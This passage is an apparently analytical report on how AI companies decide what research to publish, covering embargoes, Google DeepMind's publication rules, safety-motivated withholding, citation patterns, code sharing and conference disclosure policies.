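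An embargo shifts risk from the company to its researchers. Publishing after the embargo is harmless to the company only if rivals have already found the same method, and in that case one of them could publish it first. If another company finds the method in month four and also has a six-month embargo, its paper will not appear until month ten, so the original team is safe. A university group that finds it in month four can post a paper that week and take priority, which may leave the company's researchers with much less credit.

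Higher stakes make immediate publication nearly impossible to justify. If a month's lead is worth $50 million, publishing at once costs the company $200 million. That is twice what it would spend on all 100 salaries, so no discount on pay could make up the loss. The company can still publish after an embargo, or publish work that gives away no lead.

### Whether the bargain survives AI salaries

Pay for the best AI researchers has risen far beyond anything in Stern's sample. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers in the United States to Census Bureau earnings records. Between 2001 and 2021, the annual earnings needed to be in the top 1% rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million in industry and from $301,000 to $392,000 in universities, in 2015 dollars. Researchers who moved from a university to industry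 ended up earning 63% more than similar people who moved between universities, and they published about 65% fewer papers a year.

These moves show that many researchers accept jobs where they publish less, but not how much they value publishing. Moving to industry also brings more computing power and different work, and some who left may have been glad to stop writing papers.

Offers then went much higher. In summer 2025 the New York Times reported that Meta had offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $250 million over four years. A 15% discount on that package would be more than $9 million a year, a lot to give up for the right to publish. Stern's model also implies that researchers can claim more of the value they create when several employers bid for them, so an open employer may have to pay as much as a secretive one, or more.

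Publishing probably still matters at the start of a career. Deitke had built his reputation on public work, including an award-winning conference paper and an openly released model at the Allen Institute for AI. A student with no such record has more to gain from a job that allows papers, and Miserocchi and colleagues found that a publication helped students and postdocs most. By 2026, then, permission to publish was more likely to help a company recruit junior researchers, or to decide a researcher's choice between two similarly large offers, than to let the company pay its stars less.

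### Google and the Transformer

Google's 2017 paper on the Transformer, *Attention Is All You Need*, is the most famous case of a company giving away a valuable method. Google had also benefited from others' open research. Attention, which lets a network weigh earlier words by how much they matter for the next one, came from a 2014 paper by researchers in Germany and Montreal. The design also used a method from Microsoft for training very deep networks and another from the University of Toronto for keeping training stable.

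Google gained a great deal from the Transformer itself. In 2019 it began using BERT, a language model based on the Transformer, in its search engine, and it later built its Gemini models on the same design. It also benefited from outside improvements. Its open-weight Gemma models, for example, keep track of word order with a technique that researchers at the Chinese company Zhuiyi published in 2021. Google might also have hoped to attract recruits. Akcigit and colleagues found that the annual rate at which young academics moved to large, long-established firms rose from 2.6% to 3.8% after 2017, while moves to other firms stayed flat. They link the change to the Transformer, which favoured companies with huge datasets and computers, but their figures do not separate Google from other such firms.

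Google's losses from publishing "Attention Is All You Need" in 2017 came later and were large. OpenAI used the paper's transformer design for its first GPT model in 2018 and for ChatGPT in 2022, which left Google trying to catch up in a market that its own researchers had made possible. Google received a patent on the design in 2019 but did not use it to stop OpenAI. By 2023 all eight of the paper's authors had left, most of them to start companies. In 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion in a deal that licensed the technology of one of those companies, Character.AI, and brought back its co-founder Noam Shazeer.

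Publishing the Transformer paper was not the only reason Google lost its lead. Google had the Transformer before anyone else and a capable chatbot before ChatGPT appeared, but it declined to release a chatbot that Shazeer had helped to build, and he later left. Secrecy might not have preserved the lead for long, because a month before the Transformer paper, researchers at Facebook published a translation system that also avoided the slow word-by-word processing of earlier models. ChatGPT appeared five years after the paper, so a six-month embargo would have made little difference.

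### DeepSeek's reasons for open release

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, has defended openness for reasons close to those the economists give. In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese business outlet 36Kr, he said that keeping technology closed protects a company only temporarily when the technology is changing fast, and that OpenAI's secrecy could not stop others from catching up. He saw a team that has learned how to innovate as the lasting advantage. He said that DeepSeek lost little by publishing papers and releasing its models, that engineers find it rewarding when others follow their work, and that giving things away earns a company respect and helps it attract talented people.

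In January 2025 DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model under a licence that lets anyone use them commercially, with a technical report on the training method. The list of contributors included people who had left the company, marked with an asterisk, so they kept public credit for their work. The following month DeepSeek released several of the programs it used to train and run its models. In September 2025 the journal *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, with Liang Wenfeng, the company's founder, among its authors. DeepSeek did not release its training data.

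Liang had an interest in describing his company as generous, and no one has measured how many recruits it gained by being open. His claim that DeepSeek lost little by being open is more plausible than it would be for a market leader, because a company behind its strongest rivals has less of a lead to lose. The hedge fund that Liang also founded paid for DeepSeek's research, so the company did not need to earn its costs back by selling access to its models. If DeepSeek took a clear lead and came to depend on those sales, it would have more reason to keep its methods private.

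## Selective publication: what AI companies release and what they hold back

Most AI companies practise selective publication, releasing some kinds of results and withholding others. If economists are right about what companies gain from openness, companies will publish work that attracts recruits or useful outside research, and withhold work that would help rivals catch up. Current practice fits that prediction fairly well, but companies often give safety as the reason for the same choices.

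### What the main companies release

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said that it published most of its research, but that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce this and to make sharing work on safety and policy more important. It has moved in that direction. It issues a "system card" on the abilities and risks of each major model, but it has disclosed little about how it trains its leading models since the GPT-4 report. In August 2025 it released the weights of two less capable models, called gpt-oss, without their training data.

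Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, decides what research to publish based on its subject. It explained in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it generally does not publish research on making models more capable, because it does not want to speed up AI progress. It does publish research on how models work internally and how they can misbehave. It sells access to its Claude models without releasing their weights.

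Meta released more for several years. In July 2024 it published the weights of its Llama 3.1 models and a long paper on how it had trained them, but not the training data. A year later its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" because of the risks of superintelligent AI.

The main Chinese companies have also released weights and technical reports while keeping their training data private. Moonshot AI did this with Kimi K2 in July 2025, as DeepSeek had done with R1. Alibaba released the weights of many of its Qwen models but offered Qwen3-Max, its strongest model in September 2025, only as a service. This fits the idea that companies share most freely where they have the smallest lead to lose.

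### Google DeepMind's 2025 rules

In April 2023 Google merged its Brain research team with DeepMind, the London laboratory it had bought in 2014, to form Google DeepMind. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its publication review and put a six-month embargo on "strategic" generative AI papers. The newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

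Managers also refused some papers altogether, including ones that contained sensitive details of Gemini or showed it doing worse than competitors, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. They blocked some work on vulnerabilities in other companies' systems to avoid seeming hostile. These systems included OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*.

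A six-month delay in publishing need not hurt a company's recruitment much, as the earlier embargo calculation showed. Refusing to publish does more damage, and one researcher told the Financial Times that being unable to publish was a "career killer". Refusals also go beyond protecting trade secrets. A paper showing that a rival's model beats Gemini gives the rival little it could use, so the likely reason for blocking it is to protect Gemini's reputation.

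DeepMind acknowledged changing its policy but said it still shared a great deal of research. It said the changes were meant to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to research outside the company. The details of the refusals come from anonymous current and former staff.

Nicholas Carlini, who studies attacks on machine-learning systems, made a similar complaint under his own name a few weeks before the Financial Times report. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) wrote that he joined Google Brain in 2018 and left because getting papers approved had become considerably harder over several years. He had kept publishing only by pushing his papers through regardless of the rules, so the problem would not have shown in his publication count. He believed that research on the flaws of machine learning should be open by default, and that scientific papers should not contain publicity or legal hedging.

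Carlini accepted some secrecy. He joined Anthropic, which by his account does not publish its work on training the best models or designing products because it does not regard that work as research. It publishes its safety research because it thinks companies should not compete on safety. Carlini had also considered a university post and a new non-profit organisation, either of which would probably have left him freer to publish. He chose Anthropic mainly because he wanted to influence the design of large models before their release. He said he had received some special treatment there and did not know whether others could get the same assurances.

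### Did the rules drive researchers away?

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, August 2026) reports figures from Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks technical staff, based on public information about 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 of these people for every one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, the ratio had fallen to about two to one. DeepMind made 49% of all such hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23, but only 18.6% in 2025–26. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules, and Zeki's researchers suggested the rules may have weakened DeepMind's appeal.

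The figures exaggerate how much less attractive DeepMind became, because the ratio of arrivals to departures depends heavily on how fast a company grows. If a tenth of the staff leave each year, a company growing by 27% a year, the rate Zeki found for DeepMind, must hire 3.7 people for each one who leaves. A company growing by 152%, the rate Zeki found for Anthropic, must hire about 16. Most of the gap between the two companies' ratios could therefore exist even if their staff were equally content. The starting ratio of 12 may also be too high, because Google merged Brain into DeepMind in the same quarter of 2023. If Zeki counted Brain's staff as arrivals, the ratio includes people who had not changed employer.

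Much of DeepMind's lost share may likewise come from market growth. Zeki found that research and engineering hiring across the industry had grown by 23% a year since 2022. If hiring in the region grew equally fast, a company that hired the same number of people every year would have seen its share fall from 49% to about 26% in three years, which is three quarters of the fall DeepMind experienced.

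DeepMind lost further ground for several reasons. Five current and former employees told Nolan about cash-heavy offers from rivals, the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before they went public, low morale and frustration with Google's place in the AI race. A former engineer said that people who had joined a research laboratory before 2023 were suddenly asked to build products. Fortune (2026) also reported missed deadlines for the Gemini 3.5 Pro model and a staff revolt over defence work. In June, a Fortune writer had argued that one prominent scientist probably left for Anthropic for the better scientific opportunity, not the money.

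The shift to products is especially hard to separate from the publication rules because both followed from the decision to focus on Gemini. A researcher who could no longer get computing power for a long-term project might also have had a paper refused, and could honestly blame either.

Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% joined Anthropic, 21% Meta and 14% OpenAI. Anthropic suits a security researcher who wants to publish, as it suited Carlini, but offers little to someone who wants to publish new ways of training models. Zeki's 2025 ratios also suggest that people will join a company that publishes little about how it builds its models. Anthropic, which is such a company, hired 22 people for every one who left, while Meta, which had released far more, hired three.

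The leavers' specialities fit either explanation. Among leavers, 19.2% worked on language models or systems that combine text with images or sound, compared with 15.6% of joiners. DeepMind's embargo applied to papers in this area, but rivals were also bidding hardest for researchers in it. A better test would compare how departures changed after the new rules among researchers whose subjects the embargo covered and among those whose subjects it did not. It would also check whether leavers published more in their next jobs. The change would be hard to date, because Carlini described a gradual tightening that began well before 2025.

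Some researchers probably left DeepMind because of the rules, including Carlini and people who told the Financial Times that this was why they left. But pay, shares and the change in DeepMind's purpose would probably have produced most of the decline in Zeki's figures even without an embargo.

### Withholding for safety

A company may have a commercial reason to withhold research, if publishing it would help a competitor or hurt sales, or a safety reason, if publishing it would help someone cause harm. One decision can serve both purposes. Anthropic says it keeps its work on model capabilities private to avoid speeding up AI progress, but the policy also keeps that work from competitors such as OpenAI and Google.

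The best-known early case of withholding for safety was GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI published a paper about it but withheld the largest version, the training data and the training code, because it feared people would use the model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released only the smallest version at first, then larger ones in May and August, and the largest in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two recent graduates of Brown University had built and released a copy. OpenAI had no commercial product to protect at the time, although critics suspected it of seeking publicity.

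OpenAI still releases models in stages, but it now restricts who can use their most dangerous abilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity skill and at first limited the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers.

A more serious case followed in December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers testing unreleased models at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government and were consulting it on what to disclose and when. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they will not publish their methods. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen,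 has told staff to stop using its AI on mathematical problems that might break cryptography, according to The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math*.

Cryptographers disagreed about the secrecy, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI与Anthropic加强最强模型管控，不公开密码学研究方法* (2026). Bruce Schneier argued that disclosure improves security, and that other researchers would probably reproduce the findings soon if they had not already. Nick Sullivan, who has worked on cryptography at Apple and Cloudflare, accepted that others might reproduce them but thought a delay would give defenders time. Their disagreement depends partly on whether rediscovering the weaknesses takes longer than replacing the vulnerable systems. Anthropic and OpenAI aim to move their own systems to newer standards, which do not share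 the weaknesses, in the first half of 2027. If an attacker could find the weaknesses within a few weeks, secrecy would protect few people and would keep independent experts from helping.

The companies also gave up some credit. They will not say exactly when they made the discoveries, so outsiders cannot tell which was first, and a university team that reproduces the work could publish it and claim the method. Giving up this credit makes the safety explanation more believable, though the announcement was also good publicity for the unreleased models.

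### A ladder of disclosure

Researchers can often make a release less dangerous without keeping everything secret. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposed four levels of disclosure for safety research, meant to account for both dangerous information and commercial confidentiality. The examples in the table are cases described earlier that roughly fit these levels, and are not Navaie's own.

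| Level | What outsiders receive | Closest example |
|---|---|---|
| L0: public | Code, data where the law allows, evaluation tools and overall results | The Allen Institute's OLMo |
| L1: public with redactions | Public material without the dangerous prompts, weights or attack details, plus a recorded reason | GPT-2 in February 2019, with the paper and smallest model public |
| L2: controlled access | Sensitive material, for vetted outsiders only | Astra's strongest cybersecurity abilities |
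| L3: delayed release | The existence of the restriction and the reason for it now, and the material once the risk falls | The largest GPT-2 model, until November 2019 |

DeepMind's embargo resembles L3 because it delays papers, but L3 requires researchers to announce at the start that they are withholding something and why. OpenAI and Anthropic did announce their cryptography findings and their reason for secrecy, but have not promised to publish the methods later.

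Navaie would also make researchers justify each restriction to a review committee. Its members would record who could misuse the material, how they could do so, how much harm is likely, whether redaction or controlled access would be enough, which level applies, and when they will reconsider the decision. They would sign a public log giving the level, the kind of material withheld and the date for reconsidering. Anyone could challenge the decision, and a committee with at least half new members would then review it.

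The question about misuse is useful because a company keeping a purely commercial secret cannot answer it well. For example, it is hard to see how a criminal would benefit from knowing that Gemini scored below a rival. The committee is the weak point, because Navaie lets a company's internal safety team replace the outside expert when the work involves proprietary knowledge. That is when a company is most tempted to confuse commercial reasons with safety reasons. Claims that a method reduces catastrophic risk would still need a named external reviewer.

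### How an outsider could tell the reasons apart

An outsider trying to judge why a company withheld information can start by asking who would use it. OpenAI cited both competition and safety when it withheld GPT-4's training details. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge in March 2023 that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition. His answer was plausible, because a competitor building a similar model would have found GPT-4's size very useful to know, while a fraudster could misuse the model without knowing it.

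Information about safety is a special case because withholding it rarely makes anyone safer. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google had released the model to users in March but did not publish a safety report until weeks later, and critics found the report thin. Commercial haste explains this better than fear of misuse does.

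The cost to the company is another clue to its motives. Restricting Astra's cybersecurity abilities meant giving up some sales, which a company does not do for commercial advantage alone. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic have both warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (Axios, 2026) points out that tighter scrutiny of those models would benefit the two companies. The warnings may still be correct, but the fact that the companies make them is weak evidence either way.

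AI researchers tend to expect companies to hold models back for commercial reasons. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in 2025 and asked whether companies would release models that could speed up AI research. Competitive advantage came up as a reason for keeping such models private in 12 interviews, scarce computing power in 10, and security or the spread of dangerous abilities in six. The security category includes a partly commercial worry, that rivals could train their own models on a released model's outputs. The interviewees were predicting decisions about models rather than explaining past decisions about papers, but their answers suggest that commercial motives should be the first guess when a company gives no reason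 for holding work back.

An outside reviewer who could see the withheld material would be a much better judge. According to Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that until at least October 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic wanted strict control over what reviewers could publish, for fear of losing trade secrets. The previous month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that reviewers should be able to publish their main findings without the company editing them.

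Anthropic replied that its established reviewers decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right to approve reports by new firms while those firms learn how its models work. OpenAI said it does not seek to approve entire reports. It usually removes confidential details and lets reviewers disclose that it has cut a lot. Readers then at least know that something is missing, although they have to trust the company about why.

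### Attacks, defences and unflattering results

Researchers' desire for credit also affects which results reach the public. Breaking an AI system gives a researcher a clear and surprising result, while someone who protects one has to show that the protection survives every attack reviewers can think of, and a later paper may still defeat it. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, tried to measure the resulting imbalance by classifying the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security, and found 644 whose main contribution was an attack and 518 whose main contribution was a defence, or 1.24 attacks for each defence. In 15 other surveys with enough data, the ratio averaged 2.15.

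The imbalance between attack and defence papers varies by venue. In Zhang's sample, security conferences and journals published 2.1 attack papers for each defence paper, while AI venues published 1.12. Three of the leading AI conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, published slightly more defence papers than attack papers, but the computer vision conference CVPR published 4.6 attack papers for each defence paper. Research on the same general subject therefore earns credit differently depending on what reviewers value.

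Zhang's method probably overstates the problem somewhat. The most lopsided reviews were each about one type of attack, so they naturally cited more attacks, while reviews organised around a defensive technique leaned the other way. Zhang also considers the objection that a field may need more attack research when it does not yet understand its main threats. But the gap between security and AI venues is harder to explain by the choice of reviews, since both sets of papers came from the same 16 reviews.

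Companies make the public record more uneven by keeping their own defences private. They have both safety and commercial reasons for secrecy, since a detailed account of the filters that protect a chatbot would help attackers get round them and competitors copy them. Academics can attack a publicly available model without permission and publish the result. Readers of the literature may therefore conclude that AI systems are less well protected than they are.

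When employees find flaws in their own company's products, the result that would earn them the most credit may be the one their managers least want to release. Suppose a paper exposing a weakness in the company's model would earn a researcher 10 units of credit but has a 30% chance of passing review, while a paper on a modest improvement would earn 5 units and has an 80% chance. The expected credit is 3 units for the first paper and 4 for the second, so a researcher who wants credit will work on the improvement. This effect would not show up in a count of refused papers, because the researcher never starts the paper on the weakness.

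Some contracts also restrict what researchers may say after they leave. In November 2026, *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses*, an International Business Times article, summarised a Washington Post report that some DeepMind employees in London had contracts barring them from criticising Google even after leaving. Google said it does not enforce these clauses against former employees and has changed its terms for new employees. Current staff want the company to delete the wording from existing contracts, because they are not sure executives' assurances would protect them if they warned the public about a risk.

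## Citations and conference prestige

When a company refuses to release a paper, its author loses the citations and the place at a leading conference that it might have earned. Citations and conference places therefore seem to reward openness, but OpenAI's experience with GPT-4 suggests that researchers may not have to disclose much to earn them.

A citation is an entry in one paper's reference list that points to an earlier work. It doesn't show why a researcher cited the work. She may have built on its method, tested the model it describes, or needed a reference for a passing remark in her introduction. Each of these adds one to the work's citation count.

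In AI, conferences carry more prestige than journals, even though journals publish more papers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual statistical survey, puts journals at 62.8% of AI publications in 2024 and conferences at 23.8%. Computer scientists submit complete papers to conferences, several reviewers assess each one, and the conference publishes those it accepts. Because a conference has a fixed date, reviewers must decide within a few months, while a journal can ask for repeated revisions.

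AI methods age quickly, so publication speed matters. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli et al., 2026) records which models researchers used in 74,029 papers on language technology. At the three main conferences, about 70% of papers since 2023 used recent open-weight models. Papers in the two leading journals still relied mostly on models of the older BERT generation, perhaps because journals take longer to publish. People also meet and recruit at the conferences. In 2025, NeurIPS drew about 26,000 attendees, ICLR 11,000 and ICML 8,000.

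### Many models, fewer famous papers

Companies now build nearly all the leading models but write a small share of the papers. Stanford HAI lists 95 notable models for 2025, of which companies built 87 and universities built one on their own. The research group Epoch AI picks the models by hand for their performance, historical importance or citations. In 2024, companies accounted for 11.5% of AI publications whose authors' employers were known, and universities for 68.1%.

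Companies have a larger presence at the top conferences than in the literature as a whole. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found in a 2023 article in *Science* that 38% of papers at leading conferences had at least one company author in 2020, up from 22% in 2000. The share of the largest models built by companies rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021.

Since then, companies' share of the most influential papers seems to have fallen. Stanford HAI credits companies with 17 of the 100 most-cited AI publications from 2021, 19 from 2022 and only six from 2024. The timing suggests that companies became more secretive after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. But the count of six seems to exclude papers that companies wrote with universities, because Google alone had authors on seven of the 100 papers from 2024. Such joint work has grown since about 2017, according to *Investigating Industry–Academia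 Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

A separate ranking in *Analyzing the homerun year for LLMs* (Parisot and Zavrel, 2024) counts every organisation with an author on a paper, so joint work does not distort it. Parisot and Zavrel compiled it for Zeta Alpha, which sells a research search engine. In the top 100 papers of 2023, Google's count fell by 59% and Meta's by 44%, while Microsoft's rose by 56%. Secrecy is one plausible cause of the declines. Another is competition, since 83 of the 100 papers were about large language models, a subject that thousands of outsiders had just taken up. Their papers could have pushed Google's off the list even if Google had published as much as before.

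### Do companies share less code, and does code bring citations?

In computer graphics, companies seem to share less code than academics. *Code Replicability in Computer Graphics* (2020) reports that papers with industry involvement came with source code or a working program 31.3% of the time, against 45.4% for purely academic papers. Both figures cover only published work. If a company's publication review blocks its most valuable research, whose code it would least like to share, 31.3% probably overstates how open its research is. But company authors may also work on different topics or use production software that they cannot release, which would widen the gap for reasons unrelated to secrecy.

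Company papers nevertheless attract more citations. In *Industry and Academic Research in Computer Vision* (2021), company papers averaged 23 citations, joint papers 11 and university papers 10, and differences in code sharing did not explain the gap. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020) points out that companies may have hired people whose work already drew attention. Publication review could widen the gap if managers mainly approve papers that make the company look good.

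Papers with public code also tend to receive more citations. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, examined papers accepted at five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that those with public code had more than twice as many citations on average as those without. In graphics, papers from 2014 that shared code had a median of 67 citations, against 43 for those that did not. *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?* (2022) examined 255 papers that the researcher Edward Raff had tried to reimplement without looking at the authors' code. The papers he reproduced received more citations, and so did papers with code.

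All these studies compare papers whose authors chose whether to release their code, and authors with a strong paper have more reason to release it. Suppose half the papers at a conference are strong and would get 40 citations each with or without code, while the other half are weak and would get 10. If authors release code for 80% of the strong papers and 20% of the weak ones, papers with code average 34 citations and papers without it average 16. Code then appears to double citations, although it has no effect in this example. Hicsonmez and colleagues say that their result is a correlation. Sharing code probably helps somewhat, because other researchers can more easily compare their work with a method they can run, but nobody has measured by how much. Comparing papers from just before and just after a conference made code compulsory would be a better test.

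Authors do not behave as if releasing code doubled their citations. The share of papers with code at least doubled at major machine learning, robotics and control conferences between 2016 and 2021, according to *What is the Impact of Releasing Code with Publications?* (2023). In 2025 the share fell at all five conferences that Hicsonmez and colleagues studied, and the decline began in 2023 at two of them.

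Companies give legal and security reasons for withholding code, but they also want to slow competitors. Hicsonmez and colleagues reply that if a paper contains enough detail for rivals to rebuild the method, the company gains only a little time, and if it doesn't, the paper has little scientific value. But many papers fall between those two cases. Raff reproduced 63.5% of the papers he tried from the text alone, and 85% of those whose authors helped him. Delaying a competitor by a few months can also be worth millions to a company, as the embargo calculation showed.

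### What the GPT-4 report earned

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is a good test of whether citations reward disclosure. If they do, the report should have earned few, because it withheld its method. OpenAI did not disclose the model's design, training details, hardware or amount of computing power, as *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) notes, so researchers could not tell what had made GPT-4 better than earlier models.

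The GPT-4 technical report was the fourth most-cited AI paper of 2023. Parisot and Zavrel found 3,384 citations on Google Scholar on 20 September 2024, more than for BLIP-2, a Salesforce model whose developers had described their method and released the model. The total is certainly much higher now. Dong and colleagues found that by June 2026 researchers had used GPT-4 in 6,513 papers on language technology alone.

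More open work still received more citations. The three papers ranked above the GPT-4 report all came from Meta, which had released the models they described, at least to researchers. The first LLaMA paper had 8,534 citations and the Llama 2 paper 7,774, each more than twice as many as the GPT-4 report, although Llama 2 came out four months later. Meta earned those citations by releasing weights and describing its method, without releasing the training data for either model. OpenAI may therefore have lost some citations by withholding its method, but the GPT-4 report still received far more than nearly any university paper.

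### Citing a method and citing a product

The GPT-4 report could attract so many citations because most people who cited it did not need to know how OpenAI had built the model. In *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) sorted 1.4 million citations of AI models by whether the citing paper only mentioned a model, used it, or modified it. Counting every citing paper as a user would have overstated use by 160% over five years, because about 26 papers cited a model for every 10 that used or modified one. The table adds a fourth kind of citation, for reuse of the method.

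| Why researchers cite the work | What its developer must provide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| To mention a model | An announcement | A survey that lists GPT-4 |
| To use it as a tool | Access, free or paid | A study in which GPT-4 labels the data |
| To modify it | Weights, or a paid tuning service | A medical chatbot built from Llama 2 |
| To reuse its method | A full description, preferably with code | BERT, which Google built on the Transformer |

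OpenAI could earn the first two kinds of citation by selling a popular product, without disclosing anything about its method. A small laboratory with few customers can't count on that, so if it wants citations, it has to release weights or describe a method that others can use. This gives it a further reason for the openness that DeepSeek's founder defended. Trišović and colleagues found that 78% of the models that scientists had adopted since 2019 were open. Scientists also modified open models more often than closed ones, in 40% of cases compared with 18%.

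Researchers who rely on closed models make their own work less open. Nearly half of the language papers published since 2023 used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Dong and colleagues found that a third of the papers using such models relied on at least one that its developer had since shut down, and in 1,348 papers every closed model was gone. Nobody can rerun those experiments through an official service, even if the authors shared all their code. Downloaded weights keep working after a company stops supporting them. Papers also gave the exact version in only 14% of their mentions of closed models.

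Some of the credit for GPT-4 shifts from individual researchers to the company. OpenAI asks readers to cite the GPT-4 Technical Report as "OpenAI (2023)" and lists individual contributions at the end, so a researcher who solved a hard problem for the model shares one citation with a very large team.

### What conferences ask for

Conferences have mostly encouraged disclosure without requiring it. In 2019 NeurIPS introduced a checklist on which authors stated whether their paper included the details needed to reproduce it. The conference also asked for code and ran a challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce accepted papers, though they took on only 173 of the 1,427. Joelle Pineau and colleagues, who organised the programme, reported in 2021 that about three quarters of accepted papers came with code in 2019, up from about half the year before. Code sharing was rising across the field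 at the time, so the new policy probably caused only part of the increase.

The effect does not seem to have lasted. Hicsonmez and colleagues estimated that 40% to 50% of papers had code available, depending on the conference. Their automated check of published links is not directly comparable with the 2019 figures, but code availability fell in 2025 while the checklist was in force. NeurIPS and ICLR tell reviewers that they may read submitted code but do not have to. ICML says that reproducibility and easy access to code will count in its decisions, but lets reviewers ignore the supplementary material. VLDB, a leading database conference, requires code.

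Hicsonmez and colleagues instead propose asking for evidence that companies could provide without giving up much. Authors would submit software logs from training and testing, the model's outputs, and the short program that scores them. In a small trial, reviewers needed about five minutes to check a simple scoring program and up to an hour for a complicated one. This would catch mistakes and make cheating harder, although a determined author could forge the files. It would do little to help anyone build on the method.

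### Honours for companies that share

Conference prizes can also reward openness. In November 2025 NeurIPS gave one of its four best-paper awards to *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang et al., 2025), by Alibaba's Qwen team and collaborators (NeurIPS, 2025). The team added a "gate", a small learned control that can turn down the output of each part of the Transformer's attention mechanism, and compared more than 30 variants on models trained with up to 3.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). This simple addition made training more stable and improved performance. The team released its code and models.

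The committee called the team's sharing of its results "highly commendable", especially given "a move away from open sharing of scientific results around LLMs". It noted that the work needed industrial-scale computing power, which few universities have. Five of its 14 members listed a company among their employers, and two of those worked at Google DeepMind, which had tightened its publication rules.

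Alibaba would probably have published this work even without the prospect of an award. It uses the gate in its Qwen3-Next models and has released their weights, so competitors could have found the gate by reading the models' code. Alibaba gave away more by publishing its comparison of the variants, which saves others from repeating the experiments.

DeepSeek likewise faced peer review only after releasing its model, and *Nature* published the R1 paper eight months after the weights came out. The journal reported that eight experts reviewed the paper and that their questions led DeepSeek to say more about its training data and the model's safety. DeepSeek also disclosed that the reasoning stage of training had cost about $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the underlying model. When a reviewer suggested that R1 might have learned from OpenAI's models, DeepSeek said that it had not copied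 their reasoning examples but that text collected from the web might include some of their output. Peer review can therefore draw out facts that a company left out of its report, at least when the company wants the journal's approval. But *Nature* has also relaxed its standards for a company, publishing Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 paper in 2024 without the code.

### How much a venue can demand

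A conference or journal can demand only what a company is willing to accept, because the company can always issue a technical report instead. This is an attractive alternative for a famous laboratory, as the GPT-4 report showed. Readers then lose the checks that reviewers would have made. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, sampled 40 technical reports on open-weight models and found 73 claims of a new design or training method. The developers had run a controlled comparison with and without the new feature for only 19 of them. Only one report disclosed all three of the training data mixture, the amount of text and the computing power. These developers had at least released their weights, so reports on closed models are unlikely to be better.

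A strict rule could still be worthwhile, because most papers without code probably come from universities. Combining the graphics study's sharing rates with the computer vision study's mix of authors suggests that about two thirds of papers without code are purely academic. This estimate is rough because it mixes two fields and uses data from before 2021. Academics say that they have no time to tidy their code or that the student who wrote it has left. They need conference acceptance for their careers and would probably share their code if conferences required it.

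Suppose a conference receives 300 papers without code each year, 200 from universities and 100 with company authors. To other researchers, a paper is worth 3 units, its code 1 and peer review 0.5. If the conference requires code, 180 university papers add it and 20 appear online without review, for a net gain of 170 units. Of the company papers, 40 add code, 45 become technical reports and 15 never appear, for a net loss of 35. The rule gains 135 units overall, and would break even only if a company paper were worth about 12 times as much as its code. Few papers are worth that much, but a rule that kept one as important as the Transformer paper private could do more harm than good.

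The conference could reduce that risk by letting companies keep code private and marking the paper accordingly. Hicsonmez and colleagues suggest publicly labeling each paper's status, with "proprietary" as one option. The conference could also reserve its awards for papers with code, which would encourage companies to share without pushing them to leave. Several conferences acting together could demand more than a single conference, since authors could not simply take their papers elsewhere. Journals in structural biology have long had that advantage, because researchers in the field must deposit their structures wherever they hope to publish.

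### STOC's response to papers written with AI

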